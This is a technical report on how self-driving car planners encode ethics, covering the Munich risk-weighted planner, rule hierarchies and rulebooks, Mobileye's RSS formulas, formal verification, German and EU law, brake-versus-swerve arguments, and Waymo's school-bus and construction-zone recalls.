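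Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the car. But harm to people in other vehicles also rose by about a third, which in absolute terms is twice the increase for the car's own occupants. The dissertation does not discuss this larger shift. It may still be fair, since bodywork and airbags protect those people, but much of the added harm from protecting cyclists fell on drivers who had no say in how the car was programmed.

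The simulations produced little accident data, as the preprint notes. The whole gain for pedestrians and cyclists was about two fewer serious injuries in 2,000 scenarios, many of which were built to be dangerous. The gap between the ethical planner and the one that minimised only total risk was even smaller, so the test gives little reason to think that the extra principles improved on simply minimising total risk. The worst-off principle, used alone, caused more harm to every group than the selfish planner did, including the cyclists and pedestrians it might seem designed to protect. This is probably because a planner that ignores probability does little to make crashes less likely.

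Capping risk reduced total harm more than any choice of weights did. When Geisslinger added a maximum acceptable risk of one in 100,000 to the ethical planner, total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00, and each group's share of it stayed about the same. A stricter cap of one in a million raised it to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes the rise to the artificial traffic, where slowing down can be dangerous because the vehicles behind never brake.

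Geisslinger found that the trajectories of the ethical and selfish planners usually differed so little in any one scenario that an observer would hardly notice. The difference in harm appeared only over many scenarios. In some scenarios, though, the trajectories favoured by two principles ended more than ten metres apart after two seconds. Geisslinger suggests collecting scenarios where the principles favour clearly different trajectories and using them to test how a manufacturer's car behaves. Outsiders could run these tests without seeing the code.

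Anyone who has the software can easily switch between the planners. In the public code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, one word added to the command that starts the evaluation selects the ethical, selfish or standard weights, and the rest of the program stays the same.

The planner is not yet fast enough for a car. On one core of a laptop processor, the standard planner needed 1.1 milliseconds for each candidate, and estimating risk and responsibility added 1.6. A hundred candidates would take more than a quarter of a second, but the planner is supposed to decide every tenth of a second. Geisslinger expects that faster code and parallel processing would make it fast enough. Applying the ethical principles, by combining the risks into a final score, took only about 0.1% of the added time. Nearly all the rest was spent estimating the risks, which a careful planner would need to do with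 or without ethical principles.

### Objections to the mixture

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) responded to the Munich planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, which appeared in the same journal as the planner. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) summarize the objections in this debate in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*. Critics argue that the planner takes some established ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly conflict in certain scenarios.

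The complaint about context is persuasive for the worst-off principle. Rawls meant it for choosing the basic institutions of a society, and imagined people who could not tell how likely they were to end up in any given position. The Munich planner applies it to a single manoeuvre and disregards the probabilities it has just calculated. The worst-off planner's poor results in simulation suggest that the principle does not transfer well.

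Conflict between the principles is less clearly a fault. Geisslinger's dissertation defends combining them because each gives an unacceptable answer in some cases, and the weights determine which one prevails when they disagree. But in a weighted sum, a large enough cut in total risk can make up for any amount of inequality, and someone who regards equal treatment as a right would reject that trade whatever the weights. The maximum acceptable risk is the only limit on such trades, and it holds only while the car has a candidate trajectory that stays within it.

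Paulo and Kirchmair returned to the subject in a 2025 book, *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. In a review titled *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025) writes that they want policymakers to take account of both moral theory and public opinion, and to write regulation that programmers can turn into code. Hölzer argues that the book lacks an engineer's point of view and that a car facing a crash should brake by default rather than swerve.

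If cars braked in their lane by default in an emergency, the weights would matter less, because a car that does this does not steer towards anybody new. The default would make little difference to ordinary driving, where a car passing a cyclist still has to choose how wide a gap to leave.

### A planner that learns from risk

The Munich planner calculates an ethical cost for each candidate. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, instead used a similar cost to train a neural network called EthicAR. They used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, guided by rewards. The network earns rewards for driving well and accumulates a cost for endangering people. As in the Munich formulation, this cost combines the probability of a collision with the severity of harm. Training aims for the highest reward that keeps the expected total cost below a set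 limit, and the penalty for risk increases if the cost exceeds that limit.

The trained network chooses a speed, a position in the lane and a time in which to reach them. Conventional software then calculates a smooth path to that target and steers the car along it. Li and Okhrin trained the system on recordings of real traffic with cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Dangerous moments are rare in these recordings, so the training procedure repeated them more often than ordinary ones. Li and Okhrin report that the system reduced ethical risk compared with other methods and still drove well.

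The risk estimates used information that a car on the road would not have. A network predicted the movements of other vehicles from what had happened so far, but for pedestrians and cyclists, Li and Okhrin used the paths these people later took in the recording, with random noise added. The estimates therefore relied on partial knowledge of the future for the very people the system is supposed to protect.

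Training also changes where the ethical judgement is located. In the Munich planner, the weight on total risk is a number that an engineer can read and change in seconds. In EthicAR, the cost function shapes the network during training, and the trained network then picks its targets without adding up anyone's risk. That brings it closer to an implicit ethical agent. Anyone who wanted it to give cyclists more or less protection would have to change the cost function and retrain the network.

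### Risk from the other driver's seat

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the Munich planner estimates every risk from the car's point of view. With its own path known exactly, a car overtaking through another driver's blind spot might calculate that the manoeuvre is safe. But the other driver, who has barely seen the car, has good reason to feel endangered. The researchers argue that risk can differ between two road users because each is uncertain about different things, and because the same crash can injure one much more than the other.

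They say that the Munich planner accounts for neither difference. They are right about uncertainty, but the Munich harm model does distinguish the injuries on each side. It calculates a larger change in speed for the lighter party and uses separate coefficients for people not enclosed in a vehicle.

Their own planner calculates the risk each road user poses to the car and the risk the car poses to each road user. To calculate the second risk, the planner must estimate how well other people can predict the car's next move. It then minimises one of three risk measures, together with a penalty for slow progress. The egoistic measure counts only the car's own risk, the altruistic measure counts only the risk to others, and the collective measure is the average of the two.

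The choice changes how the car drives. In a simulated left turn at a T-junction, the egoistic car went ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the altruistic and collective cars stopped to let it pass. At a merging point, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well. Otherwise it slowed down and took a wider gap further back. Considering other people's risk did not always make the car more cautious, and sometimes got it to its destination sooner.

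Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 CommonRoad scenarios seven times each. Of these scenarios, 547 were at T-junctions and the rest were at merges and on an American highway. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic cost and three times with each of the altruistic and collective costs, for low, moderate and high uncertainty among the other road users. Compared with the egoistic car, the collective car accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk for itself and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%.

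The altruistic car had the highest total risk because the danger it took on outweighed the benefit to others. The collective car did as well as the egoistic one or better, and its advantage was largest when other road users could predict its behaviour well. Its good score on total risk is unsurprising, since it was minimising that quantity. The trade-off between the car's risk and everyone else's is more informative. It is in the same direction as in the Munich result, where a small increase in harm to the car's occupants accompanied a large reduction for pedestrians and cyclists.

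As in the Munich test, the other road users kept to their paths whatever the car did, so nobody could brake for a car that merged too boldly or let in one that waited. The researchers also set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about the car's movements, because models of how well people can predict a self-driving car are still at an early stage. A real car would have to estimate that uncertainty. If it overestimated how predictable it was, the collective planner would send it into narrow gaps that other drivers did not expect it to take.

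## Planners that rank rules, and the laws that limit them

A planner that adds up weighted penalties can accept extra risk to a cyclist if doing so saves enough time. Some engineers instead rank rules by importance, so that no gain on a lower rule can justify breaking a higher one.

The difference shows when a van has broken down in the ego vehicle's lane, beside a solid centre line that drivers may not cross. The car can wait behind the van, perhaps for hours, or cross the line and pass. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in which a Tesla stayed behind a slow cyclist on a no-passing road.

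### Constraints for collisions, costs for traffic law

In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, the Stanford engineers Gerdes and Thornton (2016) match two schools of ethics to two tools of control engineering. Consequentialism, the approach behind the shell-game robot's ethical layer, corresponds to a cost function. Deontological ethics, which holds that some actions are wrong whatever their results, corresponds to a constraint. They conclude that a car needs both tools.

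Some planners make avoiding collisions a constraint, because no amount of smooth steering should make up for a crash. An engineer could instead penalise a collision a million times as heavily as a sharp turn of the wheel, but weights that far apart can destabilise the calculation and produce extreme commands.

Gerdes and Thornton think traffic laws work better as costs because human drivers already treat them that way. People cross a double yellow line to get round a double-parked car, and other drivers expect them to. Gerdes and Thornton admit that a machine programmed to bend the law is "somewhat unsettling", but a car that never bent the law would hold up traffic.

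In one simulation, a car approached an obstacle on a two-lane road with a shoulder. With both edges of the lane as hard constraints, the car stopped. Stopping might be safest for the car itself, but the car and the obstacle then formed a larger obstacle for everyone behind. With the edges as soft constraints, which the car could break at a penalty, it drove round. Engineers can set a low penalty for crossing the centre line in a passing zone and a high one where the car cannot see far enough ahead, so that it uses the shoulder instead. *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (Thornton, 2018) reports experiments with an automated vehicle on an obstructed road with a double yellow line.

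Sometimes no trajectory satisfies every constraint, for instance when the van comes into view too late and an oncoming car fills the other lane. The software then replaces the constraints with very high penalties, ranked in a fixed order. Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist carries the highest penalty, followed by hitting another vehicle, then hitting an object. Gerdes and Thornton rank collisions instead of injuries because a car can recognise a cyclist more reliably than it can predict an injury such as a broken leg. They accept that the car might therefore cause heavy property damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury.

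### Strict ranking and where it breaks

A lexicographic planner ranks trajectories by using a lower rule only to break ties on a higher one, much as Bremner and colleagues' robot ranked its actions. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, apply this method to a scenario with a broken-down vehicle. Their planner puts avoiding collisions first, making progress second and staying in the lane third. The table shows their scores for five trajectories, where zero means the car fully obeys the rule.

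| Trajectory | Collision | Lack of progress | Leaving the lane | Combined number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass with the same sideways distance, but stay out | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass, get furthest ahead and stay out | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in the lane and stop | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Stay in the lane and hit the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The car passes and returns to its lane. If staying in the lane ranked above making progress, the same scores would make it stop and wait. Neither result requires tuning a weight, and anyone who can read the list can predict what the car will do.

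The scores still depend on how engineers measure a violation. The two trajectories at the top of the table take the car equally far over the line, so measuring distance alone would not distinguish them. Halder and colleagues therefore combine distance with time spent outside the lane.

Strict ranking works badly when the scores are continuous, because a tiny gain on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. In an example from Halder and colleagues, where lower scores are better, one trajectory scores 3.005 on the higher rule and 100 on the lower, and another scores 3.006 and 2. The planner must choose the first because it is better by 0.001 on the higher rule. Similarly, if the highest rule were to minimise risk to other people, and passing the van added a risk of one in a trillion, the car would wait behind the van for as long as it stayed there.

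Halder and colleagues fix this by rounding violations into coarse steps. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 kilometre an hour might count as the same violation, and exceeding it by 10 as a worse one. Steps also let the planner combine the scores into a single number that preserves the ranking, as in the last column of the table. With two possible scores for collisions, seven for progress and four for the lane, the number can be 32 times the collision score, plus 4 times the progress score, plus the lane score. The lower rules always add up to less than 32, so they can't outweigh a collision.

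Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lexicographic Descent* that, in general, no fixed set of weights can make a higher rule always take priority over a lower one when scores are continuous. Even if the higher rule counts a thousand times as much, a violation of 0.001 on it counts only as much as a violation of 1 on the lower rule.

The steps don't fully remove the sensitivity. If a boundary between two steps falls between 3.005 and 3.006, that tiny difference again determines which trajectory the planner chooses. Within a step, the planner may choose a trajectory that is slightly worse on a higher-ranked rule because it is better on a lower-ranked one. Whoever sets the steps therefore decides how much safety the car may give up for progress, much as an engineer does by choosing a weight.

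Ranking also takes computing time. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) reports that planning with N ranked rules can require solving up to 2^N optimisation problems, or 1,024 for ten rules. Its planner solves only two, whatever the number of rules, and runs about seven to ten times a second. A common alternative is to optimise one rule at a time, but Penlington and colleagues point out that this can produce a poor solution because it leaves out the lower rules while optimising a higher one. Their method considers all the rules together and gradually shrinks the weights on the lower ones, and it did better than the rule-by-rule method in a driving case study.

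Some planners rank people as well as rules. Li and Okhrin describe a 2020 controller by Wang and colleagues that ranks road users by priority and reduces the risk of hitting them in that order. Under a strict ranking of this kind, the slightest gain in safety for the highest-ranked person would justify any danger to the lowest-ranked.

### Rulebooks

A complete ranking forces designers to settle every priority, including ones they have no view on. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a more flexible system that they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by Aptiv. A rulebook is a set of rules in which only some pairs are ranked. An outcome scores zero on a rule if the car follows it, and higher the more the car breaks it. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which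 it does worse, it does better on some more important rule.

In their version of the obstacle scene, the most important rule is not to get stuck. Staying in the lane and keeping a minimum distance from obstacles come next, with neither ranked above the other. Keeping the path short comes last. The car can stop, squeeze past inside its lane, or cross the line and keep the minimum distance. The rulebook ranks both ways of passing above stopping, but it doesn't rank one above the other, because each breaks a rule that the other keeps.

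When the rules don't specify which of two takes priority, someone has to decide. Censi and colleagues tried ranking lane keeping above clearance, and the reverse, in planning experiments for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe. The planned path passed close to the obstacle when lane keeping came first and crossed the lane line when clearance did.

Censi and colleagues proved that designers can add a priority between unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank or add a new rule at the bottom without reversing any strict preference already in the rulebook. A regulator could therefore set the most important priorities and let each manufacturer fill in the rest. Censi and colleagues want this division because they think public debate, not engineers, should settle the priorities that concern safety and liability. Their production software had about 15 rules in 2019. They estimated that covering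 all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

Another of their experiments shows how a single priority can change a planner's choice. The planner received false information that two vehicles were about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed almost 13 metres to stop. When every collision counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to brake and reduced the speed of impact. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those that others caused, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

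With the second rulebook, the planner therefore chose a harder crash to avoid blame. Under a strict ranking, no difference in severity could outweigh the difference in fault. In the Munich planner, a large enough risk to a blameworthy person can still change the decision.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, based a safety model on the idea of fault. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and use it to express the legal duty to take reasonable care in mathematics. A car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where it cannot see well, and avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates the model in a logic of duties, as an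 obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively.

The rule against hitting anyone from behind becomes a minimum following distance:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Here v_r is the speed of the car behind, v_f is the speed of the car in front and ρ is the response time of the car behind. The formula assumes the worst reasonable case, in which the front car brakes at b_max while the rear car accelerates at a for the whole response time and then brakes at only b_min.

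Suppose both cars travel at 15 metres a second, or 54 kilometres an hour. With illustrative values of half a second for the response time, 2 metres per second squared for a, 4 for b_min and 8 for b_max, the distance is 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1, or about 25.7 metres. The broken-down van isn't moving, so the last term is zero and the car needs 39.75 metres.

Passing the van takes the car towards oncoming traffic, which RSS covers with another formula. The gap must be large enough for both drivers to stop before they meet, and the one on the wrong side of the road must brake harder. If both travel at 15 metres a second and the oncoming driver brakes at only 3 metres per second squared, the safe distance is about 90 metres. Once the gap is smaller than that, both must brake.

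Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car that always responds this way will never hit the car in front, as long as that car never reverses or brakes harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed with theorem-proving software that the model prevents collisions along the direction of travel. But someone has to choose b_max, and a very high value would make the car treat everything ahead as if it were standing still, so traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set values such as b_max.

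RSS is clear about the van only in an emergency. If the van comes into view too late for the car to stop and the other lane is clear, the car must swerve over the line. If an oncoming car is in the way, swerving would cause another accident, so the duty does not apply. None of the five rules covers whether a car that has already stopped may cross a solid line to continue its journey. A planner needs a ranking or a set of costs to decide that.

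### Proving that a car follows its ranking

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prefer proof to testing because serious crashes are rare. They calculate that a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that its cars cause no more than one fatal accident in a billion hours, and would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues applied formal proof to ethical rankings in *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016). Their system, Ethan, is a decision-making program that represents its beliefs, goals and intentions explicitly. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that Ethan is built on the assumption that its normal routines are already ethical, and that it reasons about ethics only in exceptional situations. In these situations, a separate planner produces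 several plans and labels each with the ethical principles it would violate. Ethan ranks the plans by these violations, using a policy written for the situation.

For the van, the plans might include waiting, which obstructs traffic; crossing the line, which breaks the law; and driving into the path of an oncoming car, which endangers life. If the policy ranked endangering life as worst and obstructing traffic as least bad, Ethan would wait.

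The researchers checked Ethan with a model checker, as Bremner and colleagues did with their robot. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes how such a tool can check the actual program instead of a model of it. The researchers proved that whenever Ethan chose a plan that violated a principle, every other available plan was worse. This matters most when all the plans are bad, because a program that only sorted plans into ethical and unethical would have none left to choose.

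The proof concerns what the program believes. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the example of proving that an agent will eventually believe it has reached its destination. Researchers could likewise prove that a car never crosses the centre line while its program believes a vehicle is coming. If the camera missed an oncoming grey car in fog, the program would believe the lane was empty and cross the line. The two cars could then collide even though the proof was correct. Ethan also depends on its planner's labels, so it could choose a deadly plan that the planner had marked as a minor traffic offence.

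RSS has the same gap, and Mobileye's researchers deal with it by testing the sensing separately. They propose at least two independent systems for detecting each object, so that both would have to fail before the car missed it. They calculate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate the sensing. This works only if the systems fail for unrelated reasons, but fog can impair several sensors at once.

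### Legal limits on the ranking

The law already settles some priorities. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister published 20 rules for automated driving. Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender or physical or mental constitution, when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though it allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries. People who take part in creating a risk may not sacrifice people who do not. Under Rule 8, a true dilemma, such as a choice between one life and another, cannot be standardised.

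The commission's rules were only recommendations, but Germany put some of them into law in 2021. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. In Hölzer's summary, if harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, the system must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If the choice is between human lives, it must not weigh them further by personal characteristics.

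The same section also covers the van. If a driverless car could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must enter a minimal-risk state. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to approve it. German law thus treats the solid line as a hard constraint for the car's software, and only a person can authorise an exception.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. It repeats the ban on weighing personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. It also bars a car from putting its occupants' lives above those of people outside it. A planner that minimised only its own occupants' risk, like the selfish one in the Munich simulations, would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

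These bans allow much of what the planners do. Ranking a collision with a cyclist as worse than one with a car depends on how exposed people are rather than on their personal characteristics, and the German research institute bidt notes that the guidelines and laws call for protecting vulnerable road users. The ban also does not clearly exclude the Munich planner's responsibility factor, because running a red light is conduct. But a controller would break the law if it gave any weight to road users' age in an unavoidable accident.

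Banning cars from weighing people against each other does not guarantee equal treatment. Hölzer points out that current systems cannot reliably recognise age, gender or social status, but that sensors have more trouble detecting children because they are small. Training data may also contain too few examples of some groups. A car could therefore protect children less well than adults even if none of its code refers to age.

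### Whether a car should brake or swerve

The German ban rules out some answers to a dilemma but does not determine which of the others to choose. Paulo and Kirchmair's book, as Hölzer describes it, proposes a method for making that choice. A policy has more support the better it fits both public preferences and established moral theories. If these leave the matter unclear, the method uses human rights to decide.

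They use age as an example. People in the Moral Machine survey tended to save the young, but in a smaller study by Bigman and Gray that let participants treat both sides equally, 61.1% chose to ignore age. Moral theories also conflict, since Kantian ethics forbids distinguishing by age, while utilitarian ethics may favour younger people because they have more years to live. The method resolves this conflict by applying the human right to non-discrimination, which leads to the same ban on age distinctions as in German law.

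Paulo and Kirchmair also conclude that a car should protect the larger group, and they call this preference perhaps the book's most important finding. They cite Bigman and Gray as showing that 81.6% of people still wanted to save more lives when they could choose equal treatment. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and found that the figures appear to be reversed, with 81.6% preferring equal treatment and 17.9% preferring to save more lives. If Hölzer is right, the book's evidence for swerving to save the larger group is much weaker than it seemed. The example also shows how much public input depends on the options a survey offers.

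Hölzer argues for braking by default because the results of swerving are uncertain. Swerving is justified only if the car can reliably estimate the danger it creates for others, including people it hasn't detected and drivers who react unpredictably. Leaving the road adds the risks of uneven ground, hidden obstacles and rolling over. Braking introduces none of these dangers and reduces the force of any crash it can't prevent. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote the article as a doctoral researcher. A braking default would also be simpler for a manufacturer to build and certify.

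The philosopher Lawlor (2022) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on technical limits. Lawlor argues that a fully automated car should not swerve if this puts other people at risk, even if it is right to divert the trolley in the classic case.

Hölzer finds support in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems that drive by themselves but can prompt a human to take over. The regulation permits an evasive manoeuvre only if it is at least as safe for the car's occupants and other road users as braking. The manoeuvre must not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path or force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

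These conditions support braking as a default but not as a fixed rule. Suppose the car is travelling at 54 kilometres an hour when the van comes into view 10 metres ahead. Even if the car brakes at once at 8 metres per second squared, it will hit the van at about 29 kilometres an hour. If the car's sensors show that the other lane is clear for a long way, swerving could meet all the conditions in Regulation 157, and RSS would require it. If an oncoming car is near, or a bend hides the road, the case for braking is much stronger.

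Paulo and Kirchmair's principles are closer to this position than their trolley cases suggest. They make reducing risk the overarching principle, and they also want cars to respect traffic rules and interfere as little as possible. Hölzer argues that braking serves all these aims. But braking does not always serve their aim of saving the greater number, because a car that brakes towards five people may kill more people than if it had swerved towards one. In that case, a regulator would still have to choose between the two positions, and the car would have to count the people correctly to apply the choice.

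## Judging when a rule should give way

A ranking of rules helps only if the car can identify which rules apply. Suppose a police officer at a junction waves traffic through a red light. The car has to recognise that this is an officer, not a pedestrian waving to a friend, and that the officer's signal replaces the light. It also has to work out that the rule about red lights gives way only at this junction, that it should proceed at a careful speed, and that the rule about people on the crossing still holds. Engineers would fix a failure to detect the officer differently from a failure to interpret what the wave permits.

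### What experts would let a car do

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) at Delft University of Technology asked 18 specialists which exceptions they would accept. Twelve were from universities and six from industry. Seven worked in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in Britain and one in Israel. The interviews began with open questions about what should influence how a car plans a manoeuvre. The researchers sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason, including safety, traffic law, fairness, efficiency, comfort, emissions and local custom.

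The specialists then watched a video in which a passenger is on the way to an important meeting. The car comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed, on a road with a solid double yellow line. The opposite lane is empty, but there is no passing zone in sight.

The researchers asked the specialists what everyone on the road would do next, and why, but many also volunteered what the car ought to do. Those who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Only one, a specialist in the law of automated vehicles, thought it should stay there. Several others wanted it to cross the line, arguing that a car trailing a cyclist holds up traffic, makes the cyclist uneasy and creates new risks. Five expected a human driver to take over and pass the cyclist, which cannot happen in a driverless taxi.

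Specialists used safety to argue both for and against overtaking. One thought overtaking was the risky choice, while another thought the disruption from not overtaking was worse. Agreeing that safety comes first therefore did not settle whether the car should overtake.

Suryana and colleagues drew three guidelines from the interviews. A car must always put safety first. It should obey the law by default, but may depart from it within limits when obedience conflicts with something more important. When strict obedience gets in the way of comfort, efficiency or the environment, the car should choose the practical option, provided safety is "fully maintained".

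That last condition is hard to apply because overtaking always adds some risk. Read literally, it would keep the car behind the cyclist indefinitely, just as a strict ranking can keep it behind a broken-down van. The researchers found their specialists through their own contacts and those people's referrals, and a panel of traffic police or cyclists might have taken the yellow line more seriously.

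### Scoring a manoeuvre against people's reasons

The Delft group also turned some of these reasons into numbers. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, simulated a car behind a slow cyclist and gave scores to three people. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the cyclist wants to feel safe, and the driver wants to get on. Each score stays at 1 until the car passes some limit, then falls towards 0. The driver's score, for example, is

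R = exp(−0.2(t − 10))

where t is the number of seconds the car has spent within 12 metres of the cyclist, once that exceeds ten. If anyone's score drops below 0.7, the software looks for a new trajectory. The table shows where the formulas reach that threshold. The cyclist has two scores, which the software multiplies together.

| Reason | Score is 1 while the car | Score reaches 0.7 when the car |
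|---|---|---|
| Driver: saving time | has followed closely for less than 10 seconds | has followed closely for 11.8 seconds |
| Policymaker: obeying the law | is on its own side of the line | is 1.8 metres over the line |
| Cyclist: safe distance | is more than 8 metres away | is 6.2 metres away |
| Cyclist: comfort | has been within 8 metres for less than 5 seconds | has been that close for 6.8 seconds |

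In the simulation, the driver's score fell below the threshold at 11.5 seconds, slightly earlier than the formula implies. Until then, the planner had treated the opposite lane much like an obstacle. The software then lowered the penalty for entering that lane, and the car crossed the line, passed the cyclist and returned to its own lane. It reached its goal in 18 seconds, compared with 35 seconds without the scores, when it stayed behind the cyclist.

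The scores covered only part of the judgement. They showed that something was wrong, but the driver's score depends on time spent waiting, whether or not the road ahead is clear. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold does not capture how people judge oncoming traffic or a hilly road. The engineers, rather than the software, had also decided in advance which rule should give way, by setting replanning to relax traffic law.

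The formulas set a strange limit on how far the law may give way. The policymaker's score reaches the threshold only when the car is 1.8 metres over the line, which puts it in the middle of the oncoming lane if lanes are 3.5 metres wide. All four formulas use the same constant, 0.2, so 1.8 metres over the line counts the same as 1.8 seconds of extra waiting. The constants are adjustable, but nothing in the interviews indicates how metres should be weighed against seconds.

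A related framework from the same group, by Suryana and colleagues, compares the alternative trajectories that the planner produces. It averages each person's score over a whole trajectory, multiplies that average by the person's weight and adds the three weighted scores. The researchers used it to compare staying behind with passing at a small, medium or large gap. With equal weights, passing with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest, but small changes in the weights could change which option scored highest.

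This result fits badly with the interviews, in which the specialists called safety non-negotiable. In a weighted sum, the cyclist's safety is one of three entries, and the other two can outweigh it. To prevent anyone from being left out, the formula multiplies the total by a balance factor, which shrinks as the weights become less equal and reaches zero if anyone's weight is zero. But the factor is the same for every trajectory, so it cannot change which one is chosen under a given set of weights. A cyclist with a weight of 0.01 would have almost no influence on the choice.

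The framework may be more useful for inspection. An inspector could work backwards from a car's behaviour to the weights that would explain it, without seeing the maker's code.

### Intention, deed and consequence

The Delft scores measure distances and times, but people also judge an action by the intention behind it. The philosopher Veljko Dubljević has proposed that cars do the same. *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) sets out the agent-deed-consequence model, which Dubljević had developed with the neuroethicist Eric Racine. According to the model, people make quick, simultaneous evaluations of the agent's character or intentions, the deed itself and its consequences, and combine them into one verdict. The three parts correspond to virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism.

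Suppose the model scores the intention, the deed and the result as +1 if good and −1 if bad. A driver who mounts the kerb to let an ambulance through has a good intention (+1), does something forbidden (−1) and brings about a good result (+1), for a total of +1. Another driver mounts the same kerb to jump a queue and gets home sooner without hurting anyone. This driver's total is −1 because the intention is bad. A planner that considered only the deed would forbid both manoeuvres, and one that considered only the result would allow both. Scoring all three parts can explain why people excuse the first driver and not the second.

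Real judgements need finer scores than plus or minus one, and someone has to decide how much each part counts. The car must also infer people's intentions, which is harder. Its prediction software estimates where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, but not why they are going there. The careless pedestrian and the one escaping an attacker in Kauppinen's example could follow the same path into the road.

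People who mean harm have a reason to hide it. Someone who steps out to stop a car and rob the passenger can look just like someone who hasn't noticed the car. Even a good detector would mostly flag innocent people. If one in 10,000 people who step in front of a car were hostile and the software classified 99% of people correctly, it would flag about 100 innocent people for every attacker. A car that gave flagged people less protection would therefore endanger far more innocent pedestrians than attackers. But if the car ignored intention, it would stop for everyone, and people could exploit that to trap it.

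### Exceptional scenes on public roads

Waymo's cars have already misjudged a much simpler intention, that of a school bus driver waiting for children. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo explained the failure in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The software had one rule to remain stopped for the bus and another to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include buses. After an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, some cars stopped correctly, then calculated that they were in the bus's way and drove past it.

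No car hit anyone, but Waymo knew of 12 citations. The cars had detected the bus and both rules were reasonable, but the cars misjudged which one should give way. In November 2025, Waymo installed an update on 3,067 vehicles that in effect ranks staying still for a school bus above getting out of its way. A year later, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

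Perception also failed at freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six occasions in April 2026 when Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix without recognising them. Seven more cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on one day in May. Waymo attributed these incidents to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. In a video accompanying CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a couple said their car sped through one zone with police following.

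Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April events and again after those in May, then recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognises construction zones better and ranks them above other freeway hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that it may be in one, and no longer has to be certain. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June. The Albanian news site Albeu reports in *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November over such incidents.

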